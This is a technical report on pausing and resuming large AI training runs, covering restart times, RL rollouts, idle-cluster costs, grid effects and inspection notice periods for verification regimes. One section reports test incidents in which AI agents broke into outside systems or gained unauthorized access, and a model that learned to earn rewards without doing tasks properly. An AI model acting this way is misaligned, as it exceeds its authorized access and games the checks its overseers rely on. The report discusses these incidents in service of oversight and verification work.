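**ByteRobust** has the strongest evidence because ByteDance used it in real training, for a three-month run of a model with more than 70 billion weights and a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion. Recovery at around 10,000 GPUs had often taken more than 10 minutes after engineers knew which machines to replace. ByteRobust shortens this by keeping spare machines in a low-power mode, already checked and with the software installed. ByteDance calculates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines.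 The system also keeps copies of the checkpoint in other machines' memory and on local disks to avoid a slow download from remote storage.

The same paper has the measurements closest to a planned stop and restart. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts to change the code or the data across ByteDance's training jobs in three months, 17 percent of all incidents. In the two production runs, ByteRobust handled 51 of these restarts by changing the code and leaving the rest of the software environment in place, which took an average of 57 seconds and a maximum of 64 seconds.

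In a separate experiment, the team compared this in-place method with a full requeue, in which the system ends the job, requests all the machines again and reinstalls the software. They measured the time from the request for an update until the job resumed:

| GPUs | Full requeue | In-place restart |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 s | 46 s |
| 4,096 | 545 s | 51 s |
| 8,192 | 635 s | 54 s |
| 16,384 | 768 s | 65 s |

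At the largest scale, keeping the machines and their software cut the wait from almost 13 minutes to about one. Other operators' systems may behave differently. *MoFa* uses historical data from a cluster with thousands of GPUs. Recovery there took an average of 307 seconds when the whole job needed new machine assignments, 262 seconds when only the failed machines needed replacing, and 141 seconds when the system only had to restart the training processes.

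**FFTrainer** shows what takes up the time in a poorly prepared restart. Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained a model with 13 billion weights on 16 servers and compared their system with Gemini, an earlier recovery system unrelated to Google's models of the same name.

| Stage | Gemini | FFTrainer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 s | 6 s |
| Creating the software environment | 392 s | 7 s |
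| Installing additional software | 421 s | 0 s |
| Connecting the chips and loading the state | 166 s | 16 s |
| Total | 994 s | 29 s |

Setting up software took more than 80 percent of the time with the older system. Before the run begins, FFTrainer installs everything once, packs it into an image and copies the image to every available machine.

The last stage is faster partly because FFTrainer connects the chips and loads the checkpoint at the same time. Standard software does one after the other, since a chip has to join the network before it is assigned its part of the model to load. FFTrainer assigns the parts separately and opens only the few connections between servers that training needs.

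It is uncertain how well these gains would hold up on a frontier cluster. Zhao and colleagues created 32,768 simulated workers without GPUs and connected them in 14 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for a single worker. The test covered the program that coordinates the connections but did not include loading a model or running a first training step.

**SPARe** is designed for clusters so large that a full restart would take longer than the usual time between failures. Ordinary replication avoids restarts by having several groups of chips do the same work, so that one can fail without losing the result, but three copies of the work take three times as much computation. SPARe also assigns each share of a batch to several groups, but each group normally computes only the first share on its list. When a group fails, SPARe reorders the surviving groups' lists so that they cover the missing share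 with as little extra work as possible. It needs a full restart only when all the groups assigned the same share have failed.

Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 H100 GPUs that failed every 5 minutes and took 60 minutes to restart. A run that relied on checkpoints alone completed a few steps at most. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for ordinary replication.

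The team chose the 60-minute restart as a harsh test assumption. Judging by Meta's measurements, it seems high but not absurd. Connection time rose twelvefold when the cluster grew sixfold. If that pattern continued through another sixfold increase, to about 600,000 GPUs, connecting the chips would take about 40 minutes, and the other stages would add several more. A design like Meta's, which limits NCCL to one replica at a time, might avoid much of that growth.

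### When the stop is deliberate

Resuming a run after a planned suspension avoids some of the work of crash recovery but can require other work, especially if the operator switched the machines off.

| Stage | After a crash | After a suspension with the machines left on | After a suspension with the machines switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Seconds to hours | None | None, unless machines fail to start |
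| Obtaining machines | Short with spares, up to 5 minutes without | None if the job keeps them | Start-up, checks and possible repairs |
| Starting the software | Partial or full | Partial | Full |
| Connecting, loading and first step | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Repeating lost steps | Back to the last checkpoint | None after a final save | None after a final save |

Finding the fault after a failure can take longer than all the other steps of restarting combined, but an operator who stops a healthy run skips this step. The ByteRobust paper reports that failures with a clear error message usually take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. When a job hangs, standard software may wait 10 minutes or more before it reports a problem. Engineers spent over an hour and a half on one such case, and more than 8 hours testing a GPU that was producing wrong results without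 an error message. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from numerical errors, which took from several hours to several days to investigate.

After a planned stop, the operator can also choose when to resume and have the software ready on every machine by then, which leaves less to do during the restart. A crashed run has to wait while spare machines start their software, unless someone has prepared them beforehand.

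ByteDance's in-place restarts are therefore a better guide than crash recovery to a short suspension in which the job keeps its machines. They suggest that a restart takes about a minute on 10,000 to 16,000 GPUs with well-prepared software. Meta's figures suggest several minutes on 100,000 GPUs if NCCL has to connect the whole cluster, because connecting the GPUs and completing the first step alone take almost 7 minutes. If the operator lends the machines to other users during the suspension, the full requeue is a closer comparison, because the system has to get the machines back and set up the software again.

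### After the power has been off

No published experiment covers restarting a whole cluster after a power-down. Meta's cold restart returns the GPUs to a cloud that is already running, ByteDance's requeue resets the software, and Zhao and colleagues replace failed servers in a working cluster. Restarting after a power-down would involve much the same work, but it would take longer because operators would also have to start and check the machines.

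Software images and checkpoints stay on disk without power, so much of the preparation would not need to be repeated. However, the chips lose their connections and have to re-establish them.

The hardest part to predict is how many machines would fail to start. ByteDance keeps four spares for 1,024 machines because machines usually fail independently and one at a time. Switching off a whole cluster affects every machine at once, so more could fail than in normal operation. If 1 percent did not come back, the operator would need ten replacements and have only four ready. The run would have to wait for the other six or resume on fewer machines.

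A system with replicas could probably resume training before all of them were ready. Meta's test cluster kept training at the same speed per GPU when one of its 12 replicas was missing. Resuming with 11 would lose about 8 percent of the cluster's output until the last one was ready. A few broken machines would then delay only part of the run, provided that they were all in the same replica or that the operator could regroup the working ones.

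Wan and colleagues warn that even when all the machines start successfully, some of the newly assigned ones may have declined in performance, which would slow down the whole run. Checks before the restart catch only some of these problems. In ByteDance's experience, Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects 70 percent of the GPUs that silently produce wrong results. In one case the tool caused a slowdown by removing a setting that had kept the GPUs at a fixed speed.

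### When the software has changed

After a long suspension, a run may resume with different software from what it had when it stopped. *BootSeer* reports that engineers frequently update some of the programs a job needs without rebuilding its image, and a job that installs the latest versions at start-up can pick up these changes. Copying the complete environment into a fixed image, as FFTrainer does, reduces this risk.

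Developers also change a run's code during training. In ByteDance's two production runs, such changes raised training efficiency to 1.25 times its initial level in one and 1.58 times in the other. The company holds less urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so that one restart both recovers the run and applies the changes. If a new fault then appears, engineers may not know whether the code or a machine caused it. ByteRobust can restart the run with the previous version of the code to test whether the new code is responsible.

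After a restart, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps, repeat them, and compare the new error curve with the old one to check that a change has not altered the training. An operator who resumed a run after weeks or months might well do the same. At Meta's 20 seconds per step, repeating ten steps would take a little over three minutes.

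## Suspending a reinforcement-learning run

The saving and restart times so far mostly describe pretraining. After pretraining, frontier developers train the model further by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the update makes behavior that scored well more likely. This stage can also last weeks or months. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 200,000-GPU RL job at xAI. An operator who suspends such a run has to decide what to do with thousands of unfinished attempts as well as the weights and optimizer state.

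### Generators and trainer

A rollout is one attempt at a task. For a math problem, it may be a single long piece of reasoning. For a programming task, the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns in a sandbox, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer.

In Sheng and colleagues' system, some GPUs act as generators. They take tasks from a pool, run the current model on them and put the finished rollouts into a buffer. A separate group of GPUs, the trainer, takes batches of scored rollouts from the buffer and updates the weights, much as in pretraining. It then sends the new weights to the generators.

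Sending the weights to the generators takes seconds, because the generators need only the 16-bit weights and not the optimizer state. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) transferred the 470 gigabytes of a model with 235 billion weights in about 6 seconds in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*. In *Laminar*, the trainer sends the weights of a 72-billion-weight model to a single machine and resumes training after 1.4 seconds. That machine passes them on to 127 others in less than 1.6 seconds.

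Many developers use a simpler, synchronous arrangement, in which every rollout in a batch has to finish before the trainer updates the weights. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale RL for language models still works this way. Because rollouts vary widely in length, most of the chips end up waiting for a few slow ones. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the longest 1 percent of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, and they report that generating rollouts takes 50 to 80 percent of each step.

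An RL step lasts minutes or even hours, according to Chen and colleagues. A pretraining step on Meta's largest cluster takes about 20 seconds. Letting the current RL step finish could delay a stop by hours.

Some asynchronous systems already interrupt rollouts routinely. When new weights are ready, the generators stop mid-answer, load the weights and continue from the same word. Engineers call the pieces partial rollouts. Hu and colleagues object that one answer then mixes text from several versions of the model, which may harm training. Their system, from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the weights in use at once, and each rollout finishes with the version that started it. Meituan used it on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion weights. To suspend such a run exactly, the operator would also have to save the older versions that unfinished rollouts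 still need, at about 1 terabyte each.

### What a complete save contains

| Part of the run | If the operator does not save it |
|---|---|
| Training state | The run cannot continue where it stopped |
| Queue of tasks | The run repeats some tasks or skips others |
| Finished rollouts that the trainer has not used | Generators have to produce them again |
| Text of unfinished rollouts | Generators have to start them again |
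| Generators' working memory for that text (the KV cache) | Generators recompute it from the text |
| Files and running programs in the sandboxes | Unfinished rollouts that depend on them have to start again |
| Current weights on the generators | The trainer sends them again |

The text of even 32,000 unfinished rollouts, each 65,536 tokens long, takes up only 8.4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. The KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so far, is much larger, but the model can rebuild it by processing the text again.

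A job's sandboxes can together be nearly as large as the checkpoint. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its sandboxes. A single job can request up to 32,000 of them, and about 160 machines with 250 terabytes of memory in total support some 380,000 at a time. That averages about 0.66 gigabytes per sandbox, or 21 terabytes for a job of 32,000, close to the 24 terabytes of a checkpoint for 2 trillion weights. The estimate is rough because the sandboxes share some memory and also keep files on disk.

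The saved parts of a rollout also have to match. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistent save as the text so far, the files in the sandbox and the programs running there, all captured at the same point between two actions. If the files were one command ahead of the text, the model would continue from a situation it had never seen. Neither a copy of the disk nor a copy of the running programs includes both, so Zhou and colleagues save the two together after a command has finished, while the model is writing its next reply and the sandbox is idle.

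Stopping a run in the middle of a command can spoil the training data. In one test, a simulated infrastructure fault produced an out-of-memory message inside the sandbox. The model treated the message as part of the programming problem and searched for a memory bug instead of fixing the real one.

*SPROUT* (2026) forbids programs that keep running after a command ends, so only the files need saving. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that also saves running programs, including a web browser's memory. The method closes existing network connections when it restores a sandbox, and it does not guarantee identical behavior afterwards if the task involves outside services. A live website, for example, might well change during a suspension of several weeks.

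Saving one sandbox is quick. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists 0.2 to 2 seconds to save a small virtual machine of a common type and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore it. But one of DeepSeek's machines can host up to 800 virtual machines. Saving all 800 one after another at those speeds would take 3 to 27 minutes, so the operator of a large run would want to save many in parallel.

The operator can also stop the GPUs and leave the sandboxes running. DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on machines without training GPUs, so that rollouts survive when its scheduler reassigns the GPUs to another job. This works best for short stops, because idle sandboxes still occupy memory and the platform shuts them down after a set time.

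### What can be thrown away

An operator who saves the training state can discard every rollout and still continue the run, since the model can produce new ones. The new rollouts will differ, so the run will not follow exactly the same course. If the operator discards only the unfinished rollouts and restarts them from scratch, the model learns to write shorter answers, because short answers are more likely to survive an interruption (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

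Suppose half of all attempts at a task take 5 minutes and half take an hour, and the operator stops the run 30 minutes after a batch began. All the short attempts have finished and none of the long ones have. If the generators restart the unfinished half from scratch, half of the replacements will be short, and the batch will contain 75 percent short attempts instead of 50. A single suspension distorts only the attempts in progress at the time, but the effects of frequent suspensions could add up. The operator can avoid the bias by discarding the whole batch, including the finished attempts, or by saving the unfinished ones.

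DeepSeek routinely saves unfinished rollouts and resumes them later as part of managing its cluster. Its scheduler can interrupt any job at any time, so the system logs each token as the model produces it, saves the KV cache when interrupted, and later continues from the same token. If a hardware fault destroys the cache, the system rebuilds it from the log. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later version that can halt generation after any token and release its GPUs promptly without losing progress.

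Finished rollouts remain usable after a long suspension. Asynchronous systems usually limit how stale a rollout may be, but they measure staleness by the number of weight updates since the model version that produced it. No updates happen while a run is suspended, so a rollout stored for a month is no staler than when the run stopped.

### How much work is lost

Discarding unfinished rollouts loses more work the longer they have been running. Sheng and colleagues measured an average rollout time of 290 seconds and a maximum of 828 for a model with 32 billion weights, and they note that a single rollout on a complex task can take hours. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 461 seconds.

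Take a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which half generate rollouts and half train, and assume that each generator works on a fixed number of rollouts and starts a new one whenever one finishes. If *L* is the length of a rollout and E[ ] denotes an average over all rollouts, the average age of those in progress at a random moment is:

age = E[L²] / (2 E[L])

If all rollouts have the same length, this is half of *L*. The formula gives more weight to long rollouts because they are more likely to be in progress when the run is stopped at a random time.

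| Length of rollouts | Average age at the stop | GPU-hours lost on 50,000 generators |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2,100 |
| All 4 hours | 2 hours | 100,000 |
| 90% take 5 minutes, 10% take 4 hours | 1 hour 41 minutes | 85,000 |

In the mixed case, the average rollout lasts only 28.5 minutes, but the loss is almost as large as if every rollout took 4 hours. If the operator has also discarded the finished rollouts, the trainer's 50,000 GPUs may sit idle after the restart until new rollouts arrive. A 4-hour wait would waste another 200,000 GPU-hours. The worst total, 300,000 GPU-hours, is still only about 0.2 percent of what the cluster would deliver in 54 days, the period Meta reported for Llama 3.

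Alternatively, the operator can stop handing out new tasks and wait for the current rollouts to finish. This loses no rollouts, but the stop takes as long as the slowest one. Chen and colleagues recorded a slowest rollout of 17.5 minutes on programming tasks. If rollouts last hours, waiting for them would take far longer than saving the training state.

### Measured saving and restart times

Published measurements come from much smaller systems than xAI's:

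| Source | Measurement | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pause in training for each checkpoint | Up to 256 GPUs | About 3 s, then 10 s in the background |
| Chen and colleagues | Restart of one generator machine | 8 GPUs, 32 billion weights | 119 s |
| Chen and colleagues | Restart of the whole RL job | Up to 256 GPUs | Over 300 s |
| Sheng and colleagues | Replacement of a generator machine | 128 GPUs in the job, 32 billion weights | 252 s |
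| Zhou and colleagues | Rebuilding a generator's software after a crash | 32 billion weights | 38.5 s |

Because RL steps are so long, Chen and colleagues can save a checkpoint after every one. Their system restarts only the part of the job that failed. While the trainer recovers, the generators continue their rollouts, and a generator machine can replace a broken trainer machine. On a small model with a fault in every tenth step, effective training time was 80 percent, compared with 60 percent under the ByteRobust approach of restarting everything. A full suspension leaves nothing running, so the whole-job restart time of more than 300 seconds is a closer guide to how long resuming would take.

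That time would probably be longer on a frontier cluster, though perhaps not every part of it would grow. The trainer has to connect all its chips, as in pretraining. The generators run in small independent groups (4 GPUs in one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, 8 in Chen and colleagues'), which can start at the same time as long as the network can supply them all with weights.

### The training pauses of 2026

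In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed these workloads one by one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) adds that the pause covered some of the training for its model Astra.

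This wording implies that OpenAI interrupted training already under way. OpenAI has not said whether it later resumed the same runs from their checkpoints, what happened to unfinished rollouts, or how long any restart took.

It is less clear whether OpenAI suspended its largest RL run partway through or delayed its start. In August, the company wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold, which suggests that the run had not begun. In September, it wrote that on 28 August it had "restarted the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", which suggests that the run was already under way when OpenAI paused it. If both statements refer to the same run, OpenAI held it back until 28 August. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's size. For comparison, Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was trained on more than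 100,000 GPUs.

OpenAI now has a rule for stopping such work at short notice. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers RL training with tools for all of OpenAI's most capable models.

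After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 31 August 2026). An environment is a kind of task together with its sandbox and scoring, and one run can draw on many environments, so Anthropic may have kept some runs going on other tasks. The company says that most RL has resumed, but it doesn't say whether any run stopped completely.

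The same post contains a clearer case of a run continuing from an old checkpoint. In February, during the RL run for its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. Engineers discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior. Anthropic doesn't mention any idle period, so this was a rollback rather than a suspension. The run lost three days of progress, whereas an operator who discards unfinished rollouts might lose a few hours.

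## What it costs to leave a large cluster idle

At current rental prices, leaving 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips idle wastes about $280,000 an hour. The operator has already committed the money to chips, buildings and staff, so it loses an hour of their use rather than paying an extra bill.

### The price of an idle hour

Rents are the easiest guide because they combine all these costs with the owner's profit. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82 an hour for an H100 and, for April 2026, $3.68 for the newer B200. The index is a weighted average across many cloud providers, and individual prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, gives $5.97 an hour for an H100 reserved and prepaid at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a November 2026 median of $1.60, but for a group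 of chips that mixes the H100 with weaker ones.

An operator that owns its cluster pays no rent, but its chips lose value as they age. Each $10,000 of purchase price comes to 23 cents an hour over a GPU's typical five-year life. The next table adds up an owner's costs for 100,000 chips. The prices and staff numbers are round assumptions, and the idle power comes from the H100 figures below.

| Cost that continues while the chips are idle | Assumption | Per chip-hour |
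|---|---|---|
| Chip with its share of servers and network | $40,000 over 5 years | $0.91 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $15,000 per chip over 20 years | $0.09 |
| Staff | 500 people at $250,000 a year | $0.14 |
| Electricity for idle chips | 111 watts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.01 |
| Total | | $1.15 |

At 8 percent a year, interest on the purchase price would add as much as 50 cents an hour, but the total would still be well below the market rent. The rent is the better measure of what an owner loses, because it is what someone else would pay to use the chips during that hour.

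Idling a cluster saves little money on electricity compared with the rent. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100 draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle, and the power supply loses about a tenth of what it takes from the grid. Idling one chip therefore saves 667 watts, and idling 100,000 saves 66.7 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $5,300 an hour, or 2 percent of the rent. If the rest of the servers and the cooling saved as much again, the total would still be under 4 percent.

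The last column below uses the 84 hours that a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may last.

| 100,000 idle chips | One hour | One day | 84 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's costs, as assumed above | $115,000 | $2.8 million | $9.7 million |
| H100 at $2.82 | $282,000 | $6.8 million | $23.7 million |
| B200 at $3.68 | $368,000 | $8.8 million | $30.9 million |
| H100 at AWS's reserved price | $597,000 | $14.3 million | $50.1 million |

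### How much a run is delayed

Let *n* be the number of pauses in a year, *s* the hours the run stands still each time before the order to resume, and *r* the restart time in hours. The share of the year that the run loses is:

D = n(s + r) / 8,760

The notice period does not appear in this formula. The operator loses the length of the visit, any margin it leaves before the inspectors arrive, and the time needed to restart. Suppose that inspectors announce a visit 24 hours ahead and stay for 84. Excluding the restart, an operator who stopped training at the announcement would lose 108 hours, while one who kept training until an hour before the inspectors arrived would lose 85. With five days' notice, the second operator would still lose 85 hours.

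The next table leaves out that margin and uses the 10 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues needed to restart about 100,000 GPUs.

| Visits per year | Each lasting 8 hours | Each lasting 84 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% (8 hours) | 1.0% (3.5 days) |
| 12 | 1.1% (4 days) | 11.5% (42 days) |

A run that loses a share D of its time takes 1/(1 − D) times as long. With twelve long visits a year, a run would lose 11.5 percent of its time, so 100 days of training would take 113. Restart time hardly matters here, because restarting in an hour instead of 10 minutes would raise the loss only to 11.6 percent.

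### Switching the chips to other work

The calculation so far assumes that the chips sit idle during the visit. An operator could instead use them for something the agreement allows, such as answering users' requests with a finished model. The training run would still fall behind by 3.5 days per visit, but the operator would still get value from the hardware.

Suppose switching to other work and back leaves the cluster idle for two hours in total, and four fifths of the chips do work worth the market price for the other 82 hours. The operator would then lose the equivalent of 18.4 idle hours, or $5.2 million instead of $23.7 million.

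Companies already share chips between uses on a smaller scale. WeChat, for example, reclaims GPUs from training for its online services. Epoch AI suggests running low-priority jobs on a large run's spare machines, but warns that this works only if the scheduling software can stop and start jobs quickly. Setting up new machines from scratch can take hours. Returning chips to the large run also requires a full requeue, as at ByteDance, which is slower than restarting in place.

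There also has to be enough demand for the idle chips. A company with many users may be able to fill 100,000 chips for three and a half days, but a laboratory without a public product would have to find customers at short notice and let them onto its most sensitive machines. Chips have been in short supply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rents, and the company's price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. A shortage makes it more costly to leave chips idle, but also easier to find work for them.

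The inspection may rule out a switch to serving users if inspectors need the machines to be idle or want to open them. Grid rules could be another obstacle. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the power grid, has advised planners to review a site's connection again when its owner repurposes the site for a significantly different application. NERC's example is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility. A few days of serving users might not count as such a change, especially if the owner declared both uses from the start.

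### What a sudden stop does to the grid

Power stations must at every moment produce as much electricity as customers use. When a large customer stops suddenly, the grid's frequency and voltage rise until the generators reduce their output. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only about 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. A single turbine would need three to seven minutes to follow a drop of 66.7 megawatts. On a large grid, many generators share the adjustment.

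Training clusters cause drops of this size all the time. In each step, the chips draw close to full power while calculating and much less while exchanging gradients. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs falls from 35 megawatts to 7 within milliseconds, then rises again when the next calculations begin. The swing is regular enough that Kimpson and colleagues study it as a way to detect training from outside. A suspension causes one more such drop, but the power stays low until the run resumes.

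The repeated swings may be the greater danger to the grid. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, found that the power swings in a large run were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Parts of the grid naturally oscillate at similar rates, so repeated swings at a matching frequency can build up a much larger oscillation. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused swings of about 200 megawatts, which continued until its operators disconnected it. Choukse and colleagues say the event caused no serious disruption, but Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away.

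A sudden drop in demand has to be much larger than one cluster's to endanger a whole grid. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same time. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) puts the drop at 3.8 gigawatts, while *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) puts it at roughly 3. The frequency rose across the eastern grid, and existing controls brought it back to normal, though more slowly than usual. *NOGRR Comments* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives 3.2 gigawatts as the most demand the state's grid could lose at once and remain stable. Counting only the power of the GPUs, nearly 50 clusters of 100,000 H100s each would have to stop together to reach that limit. A single cluster could still cause trouble nearby if it is on a weak part of the network.

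### Limits on how fast power may change

Some utilities limit how quickly a large customer may increase or reduce its power use. According to Choukse and colleagues, they typically also limit the size of short fluctuations and the strength of oscillations within a critical range, such as 0.1 to 20 cycles per second. Utilities also compare planned with actual consumption every 5 to 15 minutes, and a customer whose consumption differs too much from the plan may have to pay a penalty or reduce its consumption.

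These limits vary by location, and many places still have none. Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) found few state-level technical standards for enforcing ramp rates, the speeds at which power use rises or falls. NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, contains the advice on repurposed sites. It also advises planners to ask each data center for its fastest expected ramp rates, in megawatts per minute. The advice is not mandatory, and the alert sets no maximum.

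NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) schedules the first binding standard for adoption in December, and NERC expects to add more in 2027, according to FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator. According to Meier's summary, the August drafts cover studies, data, communication and monitoring but leave out technical details that are still evolving. The drafts apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more with high-voltage connections, which would include a cluster of 100,000 H100s. They also require recording equipment at the grid connection.

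Some regional operators are moving faster. *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from the California grid operator CAISO, includes a limit on ramp rates. Texas has adopted rules on how data centers must behave during and after a grid fault, and Henry notes that they also prevent sites from increasing consumption too quickly afterwards. Utility Dive reports that a site that fails to stay connected faces no immediate penalty but must investigate the cause within 90 days of ERCOT's request.

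Limits of this kind would slow a planned stop by minutes. If a utility let a cluster reduce its power by 10 megawatts a minute, a reduction of 66.7 megawatts would take almost 7 minutes. Restarting could take longer because the generators supplying the power may need one to 90 minutes, according to NVIDIA. Adding 90 minutes to an 84-hour stop would increase the lost time by less than 2 percent.

### How operators smooth the change

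Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to keep a cluster's power draw steady. One is software that gives the GPUs filler work whenever their activity falls. The team's version, Firefly, uses matrix multiplications as filler and slows training by less than 5 percent. A useful job could replace the filler, but the system would have to save and restore that job's state each time, which would delay the smoothing and slow the main run.

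Nvidia's GB200 chips have similar controls built in. The operator sets how fast each GPU's power may rise and fall, a minimum power level while it is working, and how long it stays at that level after work ends. These controls work well for a planned stop, but they waste energy if they run throughout training. In a simulation with the minimum set at 90 percent of full power, a training job used 10.5 percent more energy.

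Batteries avoid most of that waste. They charge when the chips' demand falls and discharge when it rises, so the load on the grid changes gradually. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for a single server rack that spread sudden 80 percent drops in demand over 30 seconds or more, without changes to the training software. Choukse and colleagues doubt that batteries large enough to handle the start and end of a run are worth buying, since those events are rare. They would use the chips' own controls for those events and batteries for the swings within each training step.

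Smoothing a single stop costs very little. Reducing power by 66.7 megawatts at a steady 10 megawatts a minute uses about 3.7 megawatt-hours more than stopping at once, which costs about $300 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The delay can also be short. Power smoothing added 45 seconds in Meta's full-scale test.

### Money against lost time

Epoch AI cites a projection that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At $282,000 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 148 days on 100,000 H100s. One 84-hour visit would add 2.4 percent to that bill, and monthly visits would add about 13 percent, or $130 million. A company that rents its chips on a tight budget might find that cost decisive. A government, or a company with several hundred billion dollars of backing, probably would not, especially if it could recover most of the money by switching the chips to other work.

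Time may be the decisive loss, because a switch recovers none of it and a few days can be worth more than the idle chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter, amid strong demand for its Claude 4.6 Opus model and its programming tool, Claude Code. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back by 3.5 days, the company would have lost about $150 million in revenue, six times the cost of the idle chips. This is a high estimate, since it assumes the entire increase depended on one delayed model.

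A state that wants a strategic advantage may value a week's lead far more than a company would, but no market price measures that value. How much a delay matters also depends on the state's rivals. If they train without interruption, monthly visits set it back six weeks a year relative to them. If inspectors interrupt everyone equally, its relative position doesn't change. A single visit makes little difference to a lead of many months.

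An operator can also make up some of the lost time by renting more chips. To make up for monthly visits, it would need about 13 percent more chips, or 13,000, if training speed grew in proportion to their number. Renting them for a year at $2.82 per chip per hour would cost about $320 million, or $7.7 million for each of the 42 days saved. An operator would have reason to do this if it valued a day's lead at more than that and could find the chips.

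One visit a year is unlikely to deter an operator willing to break a treaty, because it delays the run by only 1 percent of the year and adds little to its cost. Monthly visits of 84 hours would be a real burden, mainly because the run would lose six weeks a year.

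## How much notice inspected sites receive

In an arms-control inspection, the access delay can be many times longer than the notice period. A surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has a notice period of 12 hours, but the access delay can reach 120 hours because the inspectors also have to travel from the airport, agree on the boundary of the site and attend a briefing.

How much the host can prepare also depends on what the notice contains. Some notices identify the site, while others give only the time the inspectors will land. Some treaties restrict what the host may move once it knows where the inspectors are going.

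### Nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its standard agreement with a state sets notice periods that depend on the purpose of the inspection. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes the rule for ad hoc inspections, which mostly take place before a routine schedule exists. The agency must give at least a week's notice to check a state's first report of its nuclear material or later changes to that report. It must give at least 24 hours' notice for other ad hoc inspections, such as checks on material that crosses a border. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

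Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice. According to the IAEA's overview of its safeguards, the notice is at least 24 hours in most cases, but two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another inspection and want to see a different building. During these visits they may look around, examine records, measure radiation and take environmental samples.

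Both figures are minimum notice periods, which protect the host. The overview gives no maximum delay, so 24 hours' notice does not guarantee that inspectors will be inside after 24 hours. The two-hour rule comes closer to a guarantee because the inspectors are already on site. At a large data center, a similar rule would let inspectors counting chips in one hall ask for access to another the same morning.

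The protocol also requires states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Otherwise, each visa application would alert the state to an upcoming visit.

The IAEA can carry out some routine inspections without notice. More often, it agrees on the dates with the state, sometimes months ahead. A state that knows when inspectors are coming has time to falsify documents or hide undeclared work. The agency takes this into account when it plans inspections, and it relies on cameras, seals and instruments that keep recording when no inspector is present.

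### Unannounced visits to enrichment plants

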